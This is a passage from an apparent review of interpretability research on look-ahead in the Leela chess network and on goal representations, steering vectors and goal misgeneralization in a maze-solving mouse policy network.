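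Sacrifices like the one on g6 are also overrepresented. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, mostly because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When the landing squares differ, the effects are generally weaker. In L12H12, removing the other 4,095 entries then does more damage than removing the one between the third and first moves, the reverse of the main result, so that head may specialize in sacrifices.

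Jenner and colleagues also can't say what algorithm the network uses. In the interview with Filan, Jenner describes two that would fit the results. The network might start from a desirable checkmate and work out how to prepare it, or it might consider several first moves and evaluate each by its best continuation. In the knight puzzle, either method would send information from h4 to g6.

One critic argued that Leela may instead have memorized patterns that span several moves. For example, it might recognize an arrangement of pieces in which a knight sacrifice followed by a rook move tends to work, without calculating anything. He tested this on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But in the checkmate problems it solved, it estimated White's chance of winning at only about 40%, regardless of how many moves the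 mate took. A player who had seen the checkmate would be nearly certain of winning.

A member of Jenner's team replied that these problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, because it looked natural. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding any puzzle the weak network could solve. The team member also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

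The disagreement is mainly about how general the mechanism is. A memorized pattern that represents the rook's later move and uses it to choose the knight move is still a form of look-ahead. But it would fail in positions unlike those in training, where a general method could still work.

### Up to the seventh move

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied longer lines using the same network and much the same methods. He added 2,200 puzzles in which the best line is seven moves long, four by the player and three by the opponent.

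He first sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, numbering each new landing square in order, starting from 1. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. A 11223 puzzle has two such captures in a row, then a fifth move to a new square.

Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where the player's fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The third move shows the same pattern, with the strongest effect in 112 puzzles, a weaker one in 123 and the weakest in 122. Cruz suggests that the network applies similar mechanisms at different depths. In support of this, L12H12 carries information to the first move's landing square from both the third and fifth moves' landing squares in some puzzles. The pattern has exceptions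 and holds only partly for the seventh move.

Cruz also found that L12H12 is more important when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, plays a similar role mostly when it doesn't. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had little effect. The network apparently encodes the expected reply but uses it less directly than the player's own later moves.

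The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its landing square had a small effect, and the probe was only slightly more accurate than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The longer puzzles were also filtered less strictly. The small network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and there was no condition on how obvious the opponent's reply was. More of these puzzles may therefore be solvable by heuristics, and their later moves may be less predictable. The results for the fifth move are more convincing because they come mostly from the original puzzles and vary consistently.

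### Two lines at once

Cruz also tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had not done in their paper. He looked for puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the next two moves in each line at least 70%. The two lines could not share important squares, and the altered board had to make both first moves worse. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

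Patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to play A. We would expect this however the network works, because it reads B's score from that square. More interestingly, patching the landing square of B's *third* move often made A more likely too, and the same was true with A and B reversed. Information about the later part of a line therefore seems to make Leela more likely to play that line's first move.

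The two lines don't have to interact inside the network to produce this result. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's score raises the others. Suppose A and B each have 45% and the remaining moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's score by 1, B falls to about 23% and A rises to about 63%, even though nothing has changed in the computation for A. Cruz's results for L12H12 fit this picture, because in these puzzles the head seemed to carry information within each line separately. (In a few handmade positions with two different checkmates, it also carried some between lines.)

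Leela performs search in a minimal sense if it scores two first moves by their continuations and prefers the higher-scoring one. But the evidence that it does this is weaker than the evidence that it looks ahead along a single line. Cruz reports results for four groups of puzzles, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples. The effects were smaller than in the single-line puzzles and varied between groups. In at least half the puzzles, Leela also clearly preferred one of the two moves, so it wasn't really undecided. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

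Jenner told Filan about an informal experiment that supports the same conclusion. His team set up a few positions where either of two first moves leads to checkmate, and watched the network's estimate of who would win. The estimate stayed high when they disrupted one of the moves, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects, as if one working line were enough to keep it high. The team never tested this systematically because they had no easy way to find enough suitable puzzles.

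### No part that holds the aim of winning

Both studies found representations of moves, and their interventions changed how strongly the network favored particular moves. When the researchers disrupt h4, Leela becomes less likely to play the knight move, but nothing suggests that its goal is anything other than winning. Cruz's patches could shift Leela from one promising line to another, which changes its plan but not its goal. Jenner said in the interview that subtracting the probe's pattern often hurts Leela's play, but so do random changes of similar size. His team had not used the probe to make Leela choose a specific different move, whereas Bush and colleagues had done something close to that in Sokoban.

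Neither study isolates an editable part of the network that represents the aim of winning. As in Sokoban, the aim never varied during training, so researchers have no games with different aims to compare. The aim affected training through the search, which visited moves more often when they led to better predicted results. The aim may now be spread through the weights that determine which moves get high scores.

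The network has a separate output that estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and Jenner and colleagues found that their look-ahead results apply to that output too. Someone could write a program that tries every legal move and picks the one with the worst estimate, and the resulting player would try to lose. But the new aim would be in the program, and the policy network would still favor the same moves. The move it favors can also conflict with its look-ahead, since Sandmann and colleagues found positions where the network represents the winning line but plays something else.

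The critic of the original study suggested training Leela to solve helpmates, in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings, to test whether its look-ahead can serve another aim. If Leela has a general way of looking ahead, it should learn to solve helpmates with little extra training, while memorized patterns for beating an opponent would help much less. The member of Jenner's team expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than to search.

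## Chess positions where look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves, and left open how the network combines look-ahead with simple heuristics. The two can conflict, for example when look-ahead favours giving up the queen to force checkmate but a heuristic favours moving it to safety. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles where the look-ahead seems to work but Leela plays a different move. They first posted the work in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and have since revised and retitled it.

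### Reading a provisional move from every layer

The main tool is the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped partway. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total of activations, and an output step turns the final total into scores. The logit lens applies that output step to the total after an earlier layer. For Leela, this gives a provisional probability for every legal move after each of the 15 layers.

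The method, developed for language models, needed some changes to work on Leela. Modern language models usually rescale only the copy of the running total that each layer takes as input. Leela rescales the total itself after every addition, so a total taken from a middle layer isn't in the right form for the output step. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept those layers' rescaling.

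*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some language models, and proposes training a small translator for each layer instead. But each translator is trained to reproduce the network's final output, which penalizes the disagreements between layers that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to find.

To check their version, they had the layers play chess against each other. The first layer's moves had an Elo rating of 609, the middle layers reached about 1,000 to 1,100, the second-to-last layer reached 1,670, and the full network reached 2,268. The provisional moves are therefore meaningful, but the last layer usually improves them a lot.

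### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

In one puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and then checkmate on the next move. After layer 12, the lens gives this capture a probability of 88%. The probability falls to 31% after the next layer and to 6% in the final output, where Leela's top-ranked move is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses.

Sandmann and colleagues call positions like this forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them among about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using filters much like those in the original study. The right first move had to be the top choice after some earlier layer but not in the final output. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that it could continue the winning line if given the first move. Similar filters produced 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

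The right line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The filters may explain part of this, because they remove puzzles that are easy for a weak network. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Most of the forgotten moves are checks or captures, and in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead.

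Some of these failures are by small margins. In one puzzle, the network gives 35.99% to a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate and 36.12% to a pawn move. Forgetting is fairly rare outside the selected set. The paper's figures imply it happens in about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles.

Leela's value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move Leela plays. These estimates are for positions in which the move has already been made, so they don't show that the network identifies the right move beforehand. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6% for forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% for solved ones.

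The low estimate fits the moves that Leela tends to play. If *π*(*m*) is the probability of move *m* and *V*(*m*) is the estimated chance of winning after it, the expected chance is

Σ *π*(*m*) · *V*(*m*),

which averages 23.0% over the forgotten puzzles, close to the value head's own figure. More than half of it comes from the right move, which has an average probability of about 17% and a winning chance of about 76%. The value head therefore doesn't hold a confident verdict that the policy ignores. It recognizes the win only after the first move.

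### Is look-ahead still working?

A middle layer could also pick the right move without looking ahead. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, the capture already had the highest probability after the first layer, at 46%. Early layers tend to favour captures, and this capture happens to win. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the original study's three tests on the forgotten puzzles.

Activation patching again showed information moving from the third move's landing square to the first move's after layer 11. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the right move starts with a lower probability, which leaves less room for it to fall.

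In the attention head L12H12, the researchers again removed the single entry that links those two squares. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the f1 puzzle, it cut the capture's remaining probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so most of that probability depended on information about the later move.

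In the forgotten puzzles, probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the drop may partly reflect harder positions.

These results show that look-ahead is present, but not that it produced the right move in every puzzle. The researchers tested this on 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Removing the entry in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing all the other entries did so in 9.8%. A head in the next layer partly backs up L12H12, and removing the matching entry there as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

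These figures are lower bounds because information could still travel by other routes. They support the claim that look-ahead finds the move in a substantial share of the puzzles. In the rest, a simpler preference for captures or checks may be enough to rank the move first. Like the original study, these tests can't distinguish calculation from a memorized pattern that spans several moves.

### A preference for safe play

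Each layer first exchanges information between squares through attention, then processes each square separately in a feed-forward step. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and loses first place only in the final feed-forward step.

Since Leela usually replaces an aggressive move with a quiet one, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety. To measure it, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. Each term gives a position a score for one concept, such as the safety of the player's king. If *c*(*s*) is the score before a move and *c*(*s*ₘ) the score after move *m*, a layer's preference for the concept is

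Δ*c* = Σ *π*(*m*) · [*c*(*s*ₘ) − *c*(*s*)],

where *π*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to the move. Suppose a retreat raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 30. A layer that gives the retreat 25% and the sacrifice 75% has a preference of 5 − 22.5 = −17.5. If a later layer gives them 80% and 20%, its preference is 16 − 6 = +10.

In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent's pieces or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This doesn't show that a preference for safer moves causes the forgetting, because the later layers also choose much better moves, and good moves in ordinary games may be safer.

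The researchers therefore tried to make Leela less cautious. For each concept and layer, they calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that concept. They averaged the results over ordinary positions and all 64 squares to get a steering vector, and added it to every square:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *r* · *v*.

Here *h* is the list of activations on a square, *v* is the steering vector scaled to length 1, *r* is the average length of the activations at that layer, and *α* is the strength. The best setting reduced the network's emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It added the vector after layer 13, just before the last layer, with *α* = −0.5, so the added vector was half the average length of the activations and pointed in the opposite direction to *v*.

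With this setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the set the researchers used to choose the setting. On the general set, Leela newly solved 519 puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved before, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. The result was almost the same when the researchers chose the strength on one half of the general set and tested it on the other, and random vectors helped far less.

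Besides restoring forgotten moves, the steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which accounts for about 240 of the 519 gains. Some of the benefit may come from making Leela more aggressive, since the right first move in 98.3% of the selected forgotten puzzles is a check, a capture or a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well each Stockfish concept distinguishes such moves from the alternatives. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, but the correlation was moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). Three of the four safety concepts worked better than this correlation predicts, which suggests that a preference about danger matters in addition to a preference for certain types of move.

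The researchers also steered Leela much earlier, after layer 2, toward exposing the opponent's king. This recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the right move's probability barely changed through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the last layer, so the early steering seems mainly to stop that layer from demoting the move.

### Training would have favoured the right move

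Leela is trained to predict how often the engine's tree search visits each move, not to solve puzzles. If the search avoided these sacrifices, Leela would be copying its target correctly and the fault would be in the training objective. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had generated the network's training data.

On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed Leela towards the right move. The second-to-last layer's probabilities were closer to this target than the final output's in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. This is consistent with a preference that improves predictions in ordinary games but worsens them in unusual positions, which the network probably never saw in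 training.

The search succeeds because it can try the sacrifice and evaluate what follows. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the total number of visits to all the moves, *n* is the number to this one, and *c* sets how much the search explores. A low *P* delays the first visits to a sacrifice. Once the search tries it, the value head usually recognizes the win, *Q* rises and more visits follow.

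The researchers also ran the complete engine in two versions, one with the normal policy and one that took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. The table shows how often each version played the right first move.

| Positions the search may examine | 1 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
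| Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

When the engine examines only one position, it plays the policy's top move. In that setting, bypassing the last layer solves many of the forgotten puzzles but fails almost a quarter of those the full network solves, so removing that layer wouldn't fix Leela. With more search, the engine corrects most of the policy's mistakes, but a network used without such a search doesn't get those corrections.

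### What this means for changing a target

Retargeting assumes that the search controls what the system does. Suppose an editor could make Leela search for lines that win the opponent's queen instead of lines that win the game. If the line that wins the queen starts by giving up a rook, the look-ahead might find it, and a probe might decode it from the activations. Leela could still play a quiet move, because of the same preference that now keeps it from playing sacrifices its look-ahead has found. An editor who checked only the internal plan would think the edit had worked.

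Reading a network's plan may not be enough to predict its behaviour. A probe could correctly find that Leela represents a queen sacrifice followed by checkmate, and Leela could still retreat the queen. In Sokoban, edits to the stored plan often changed the agent's moves, though many edits failed. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a plan controls behaviour separately for each system and kind of situation.

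It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond this network. Four other Leela networks of different sizes also have positions that some layer solves but the final output doesn't, but the patching, ablation and steering experiments used only this one. The Stockfish terms are people's descriptions of safe play, and Leela may represent danger quite differently. The researchers also don't know how the final feed-forward step produces the preference.

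The steering reduced how much danger affected Leela's choice of move. It didn't give Leela a new goal, such as losing or collecting pawns instead of checkmating the king. The edit is evidence only that researchers can adjust a preference that competes with look-ahead.

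## Editing the goal location inside a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues studied a network that controls a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The mouse is an easier case than Leela, whose aim never varied, because the cheese is in a different place in each maze. The researchers say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to pinpoint goal representations inside a trained policy network.

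### Cheese near the corner

Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network for their work on goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the idea for the task to Hubinger and rebuilds the task, under the name "Cheese in the Corner", to test ways of preventing goal misgeneralization.

A program generates the mazes, which range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. They have no loops, so only one path connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom left and has to take the correct branch at each junction. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and ends the episode.

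The network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying still. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture. It has no memory, so it recomputes everything at each step.

This network has 15 versions. During training for version *n*, the cheese appeared on a random open square within the top right *n* by *n* squares. For version 1, it was always in the corner, and the mouse later ignored cheese anywhere else. With a larger region, the mouse was more likely to find cheese in new places, but Langosco and colleagues found that it kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues mainly studied version 5, which had learned from 100,000 mazes, and tested it with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

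Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then gave it mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned to seek yellow things rather than lines. The cheese mouse, by contrast, had learned to seek a place as well as an object.

In a small grid world, they checked that their formal definition separates a wrong aim from a lack of skill. Their method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 6.7% to one that had memorized a path and got lost when its starting square changed.

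### Predicting cheese or corner

In new mazes, the version 5 mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes passes it on the way to the top right corner. To find out whether features of the maze determine which it does, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 that had cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner.

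The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which estimates the log odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of features. Three features were enough to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
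- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered prediction accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. Those two are strongly correlated (0.886), so each can largely replace the other.

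Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse is more likely to pursue cheese that it sees nearby, as measured by straight-line distance from the decision square. This is odd, because cheese two squares away on the other side of a wall may be twenty steps off, and only the steps matter for reaching it quickly. The evidence is weaker than for the other two features, which had the expected effect in all 13 versions of the network that the researchers compared. The effect of straight-line distance disappeared in three versions and reversed in one, and the researchers themselves are more cautious about it.

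They take these results to mean that the network has several goals and pursues different ones in different situations. The statistics show that the choice isn't random, but a single rule that weighs nearness to the corner against nearness to the mouse could produce the same pattern without separate goals inside the network.

### Eleven maps of the cheese

As in the Sokoban network, each channel works as a map. The maze network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven that track the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive values around the cheese and negative values elsewhere, and the positive values move with the cheese.

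To test whether the network uses these maps, the researchers replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze, a form of activation patching they call resampling. If the channels matter only because they show where the cheese is, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls are completely different. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if its cheese had moved.

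They tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway. The 11% is harder to explain if the channels carry only the cheese's position, and the researchers acknowledge that the channels must also have a weak influence through something else.

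A broader comparison gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others picked at random.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's position matters only for the channels that track it. But those channels have a larger effect than the random ones even when the cheese is in the same place, which wouldn't happen if they carried only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked unusually influential channels. The average also gives every square equal weight, so a large change at one important junction barely affects it when nothing changes in the many corridor squares.

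### Changing one activation

The researchers next edited channel 55 by hand. They chose a place in the maze, set the activation for that place to 5.5 (the normal value at the cheese is about 0.6), and let the later layers run as usual. The mouse often walked to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of the 32,768 activations. The edit retargeted the mouse in the sense that it moved a represented location.

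Editing the activations redirected the mouse most easily to places near the path from its starting square to the top right corner. When the target was further from that path, the mouse often went to the corner instead. A member of the team gave rough impressions of the success rate, not measurements, in the comments on an online version of the work by Mini and colleagues. The guess was that editing about eleven activations in the largest mazes would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

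To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues used a normalized path probability. If the only direct path to a square has *t* steps, and the network gives the correct action at step *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, the score is

*P* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*).

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so long paths don't get lower scores just for being long. For example, a path might have four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The chance that the mouse follows it without a detour is their product, about 6.5%. The fourth root of that is about 0.50, which is a fairly high score even though the mouse usually takes the wrong turn at the last step.

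In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all open squares when the researchers edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to 1.0. The edits can fail often even when the score is well above one half. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole path directly only 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. These percentages aren't estimates of how often the edits succeed, because real paths have many near-certain steps and a few doubtful ones.

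The researchers removed the cheese from these mazes to reduce random variation, so the edited location competed with the corner but not with real cheese. The edits raised the score at every distance from the path to the corner, though scores were lower for squares farther from that path.

Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits that track cheese, beyond the eleven channels. Those circuits would have detected no cheese during the edits, because these mazes contained none. The artificial value may also imitate cheese poorly, since real cheese produces a pattern across many channels, while the edit produces a single spike almost ten times the usual height.

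### The cheese vector

The researchers also made the mouse ignore cheese by subtracting a steering vector. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse on its starting square, and took the difference between the activations halfway through:

*v* = *A*(maze, cheese, start) − *A*(maze, no cheese, start).

While the mouse moved through the maze, they added a multiple of this cheese vector to the activations at every step:

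*A*′ = *A* + *αv*.

With *α* = −1 and the mouse still on its starting square, the subtraction exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. It may not do so at other positions, because the activations change as the mouse moves but the vector stays the same. Suppose that when the mouse is at the start, two activations are 1 and 3 with cheese and 0 and 2 without it, so the vector is (1, 1). At a later junction, the same activations might be 4 and 3 with cheese and 3 and 1 without it. Subtracting the vector there gives 3 and 2, which is close to the activations without cheese but not the same.

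In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually went towards the top right instead. Random changes of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the vector does something more specific than disturb the network. But adding the vector (*α* = +1) didn't make the mouse more likely to go towards the cheese.

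This asymmetry suggests that the vector carries the information that there is cheese in a certain place, rather than a general desire for cheese. Adding a general desire should make the network pursue cheese more strongly, but adding the cheese's location may provide no new information, because the network already detects the cheese.

Tests in other mazes also suggest that the vector encodes a location. A vector from one maze worked in another with different walls, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector encoded cheese-seeking in general, it should work wherever the cheese is.

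Mini and colleagues compared the mouse's behavior after they subtracted the vector with its behavior after they removed the cheese from the maze. The two were often identical. They found exceptions, including one small maze, and concluded that hiding the cheese's location is an important but incomplete description of what subtracting the vector does.

### The top-right vector

Alex Turner, who supervised the project, describes a vector that draws the mouse to the corner. In many mazes, walls block the extreme top right, and the mouse tends to settle somewhere short of it. A colleague had noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when it could get closer to the extreme corner. Turner therefore opened a path to that corner, ran the network on the altered and original mazes, and took the difference:

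*u* = *A*(maze with open corner) − *A*(original maze).

The mouse and cheese stayed in the same places in both runs. Adding *u* often drew the mouse to the extreme top right. Half the usual strength had a small effect in the maze Turner shows, and raising it to five times the usual strength had little further effect. At twenty times, the mouse started to favour moving down and left.

The asymmetry is reversed for the top-right vector. Adding it makes the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it doesn't make the mouse less likely to go there. Turner says he doesn't know why. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority the corner has and that adding the vector raises this priority, but that doesn't explain why subtracting the vector fails to lower it.

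Another possibility is that both vectors carry information about what is in the maze, with the cheese vector meaning "there is cheese here" and the top-right vector meaning "there is an open path here". When cheese is present, subtracting the cheese vector would remove that information, but adding it would mostly repeat what the network already has. When the top-right corner is closed, adding the top-right vector would supply new information, but subtracting it would remove nothing, because the original maze has no open path there. This conjecture would explain both asymmetries.

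One of Turner's examples fits the idea that the top-right vector marks a place in the picture. When he took the vector from a very small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle. The program surrounds small mazes with walls to fill the picture, so the top right of a small maze is near the picture's centre. A vector that meant "go to the top right" should still have sent the mouse to the corner of the larger maze. But a vector from a larger maze worked well in some other mazes and, in one, produced something more like "go up, then right", so the vector may carry more than location.

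When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. He also found that the cheese vector worked in every other version of the network that ever detoured to reach cheese, although the result for version 2 was ambiguous.

### A changed goal or a mistaken belief?

The edit to channel 55 may have changed the mouse's goal, or it may only have given the network a false location for the cheese. The second case would be like convincing a man who is going to the kitchen for his keys that they are in the study. He would go to the study instead, but he would still want his keys.

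A commenter on the online version favoured the second reading. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, as a record of the cheese's location must, whereas a desire for cheese would not need to change. Subtracting the cheese vector is often equivalent to hiding the cheese, which also supports this reading.

In mazes where the mouse goes to the top-right corner, Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner. The mouse still went to the corner, not to the location those activations marked. The channels therefore represent where the cheese is, whether or not the mouse is heading there. If they represented the mouse's current destination, they would mark the corner in these mazes.

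A member of the team answered that "motivation" has to be made of simple operations that aren't motivations themselves. On this view, cheese-seeking is whatever part of the network draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, and a map of the cheese's location is one component of it. The objection that channel 55 merely records a location would then apply to any component, because no single number looks like a desire on its own.

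Mini and colleagues also note that several channels show where the cheese is, but editing them has different effects. Channel 42, for instance, seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The researchers think that each channel starts a slightly different computation that leads the mouse to cheese under slightly different conditions. We wouldn't expect these differences if the channels were simply a shared record of the cheese's location, so they are a reason to associate the channels with cheese-seeking in particular. The evidence is preliminary, though, since the researchers haven't traced how later layers use each channel.

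The distinction between goals and beliefs may also be hard to apply to such a simple network. The mouse's only use for cheese is to walk to it, so a record of where the cheese is can also serve as a record of where to go. A clearer test would use an agent that had to approach cheese in mazes with grey walls and avoid it in mazes with green walls. Editing the cheese's perceived location would change both the place the agent approaches and the place it avoids, while editing its goal would make it approach cheese even in mazes with green walls.

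The channels qualify as a goal representation in a weak sense, because they encode a possible destination and influence whether the mouse goes there. They don't represent the goal of getting cheese as opposed to something else, and the edits to channel 55 don't change the kind of outcome the mouse seeks, because the editor has to choose a place in each maze. (A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, extended the work to an agent with several targets.)

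The commenter thought this limitation would matter more for capable systems. In a small maze, it's easy to predict what the mouse will do if the network represents the cheese as being on the left. But if a system makes complicated plans, someone editing it may not know which false belief would make it put red balls in a blue basket, let alone which would do so reliably in many situations. The team member agreed, and said that retargeting the search probably wouldn't be practical for artificial general intelligence. He was more interested in how training produces goals and in what new ways of steering networks might follow from the results.

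Another commenter, who also believed that the mouse simply stops seeing the cheese, proposed subtracting the cheese vector at different layers. Removing the cheese from the input picture makes the mouse behave as if there were none, and the commenter expected subtraction to have the same effect in later layers for as long as the network is still mostly interpreting the picture. The layer where subtraction stops working would then be where the network has begun to plan its moves. But a fixed vector could also fail in late layers because their activations depend more on where the mouse is.

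### The pull of the corner

The mouse's tendency to go to the top-right corner complicates any attempt to retarget this network. When the researchers subtract the cheese vector, the mouse usually carries on to the corner, because the subtraction removes only the cheese as a destination. The mouse also often goes to the corner when an edit to channel 55 fails. Someone who wanted to control the mouse would have to deal with both its tendency to seek the cheese and its tendency to go to the corner, and one might show only after they had removed the other.

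A comment under the online version argued that corner-seeking also casts doubt on a common view of training, in which the network learns some goal that earns the maximum reward. In version 1, going to the corner always earned the reward. In version 5, the cheese could be on any open square in the 5-by-5 region, so a mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would often have missed it. The network must have also learned to approach cheese, but it kept seeking the corner even though that alone wasn't enough to earn the reward. The commenter took this as support for shard theory, which holds that training gives agents a collection of goals that become active in different situations. Another commenter doubted that anyone believed the simple view of training.

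*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked for the source of the misgeneralization in the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed strongly between them, and in many other mazes it was most active when the cheese was up. Channel 73 showed the same pattern when the cheese was to the right.

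These channels were reliable only when the cheese was in its training region. One test used only large mazes in which channel 121 was highly active. When the cheese was in the top right, the way to it was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes, although this usually wasn't the way to the cheese. The channel seemed to respond to the path to the corner as well as the path to the cheese.

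To test whether the channel helped to cause the mistake, the author altered its activity in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The proposed explanation is that many components each contribute to the choice of action, some in response to the cheese and some in response to the corner, and that the last layers add up these contributions. The author guesses that the network first learned to go to the corner, then gradually to the cheese, and that training ended before the old habit had disappeared.

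This could explain why researchers found maps of the cheese but no similar map of the mouse's corner destination. During training, the cheese moved around within its region, so the network needed activations that tracked its position. The corner was always up and to the right of the start, so weights that favour those directions could largely steer the mouse there without storing a destination. Version 1 fits this account. Its cheese never left the corner, and the network learned to ignore the cheese entirely, so subtracting the cheese vector doesn't change where the mouse goes.

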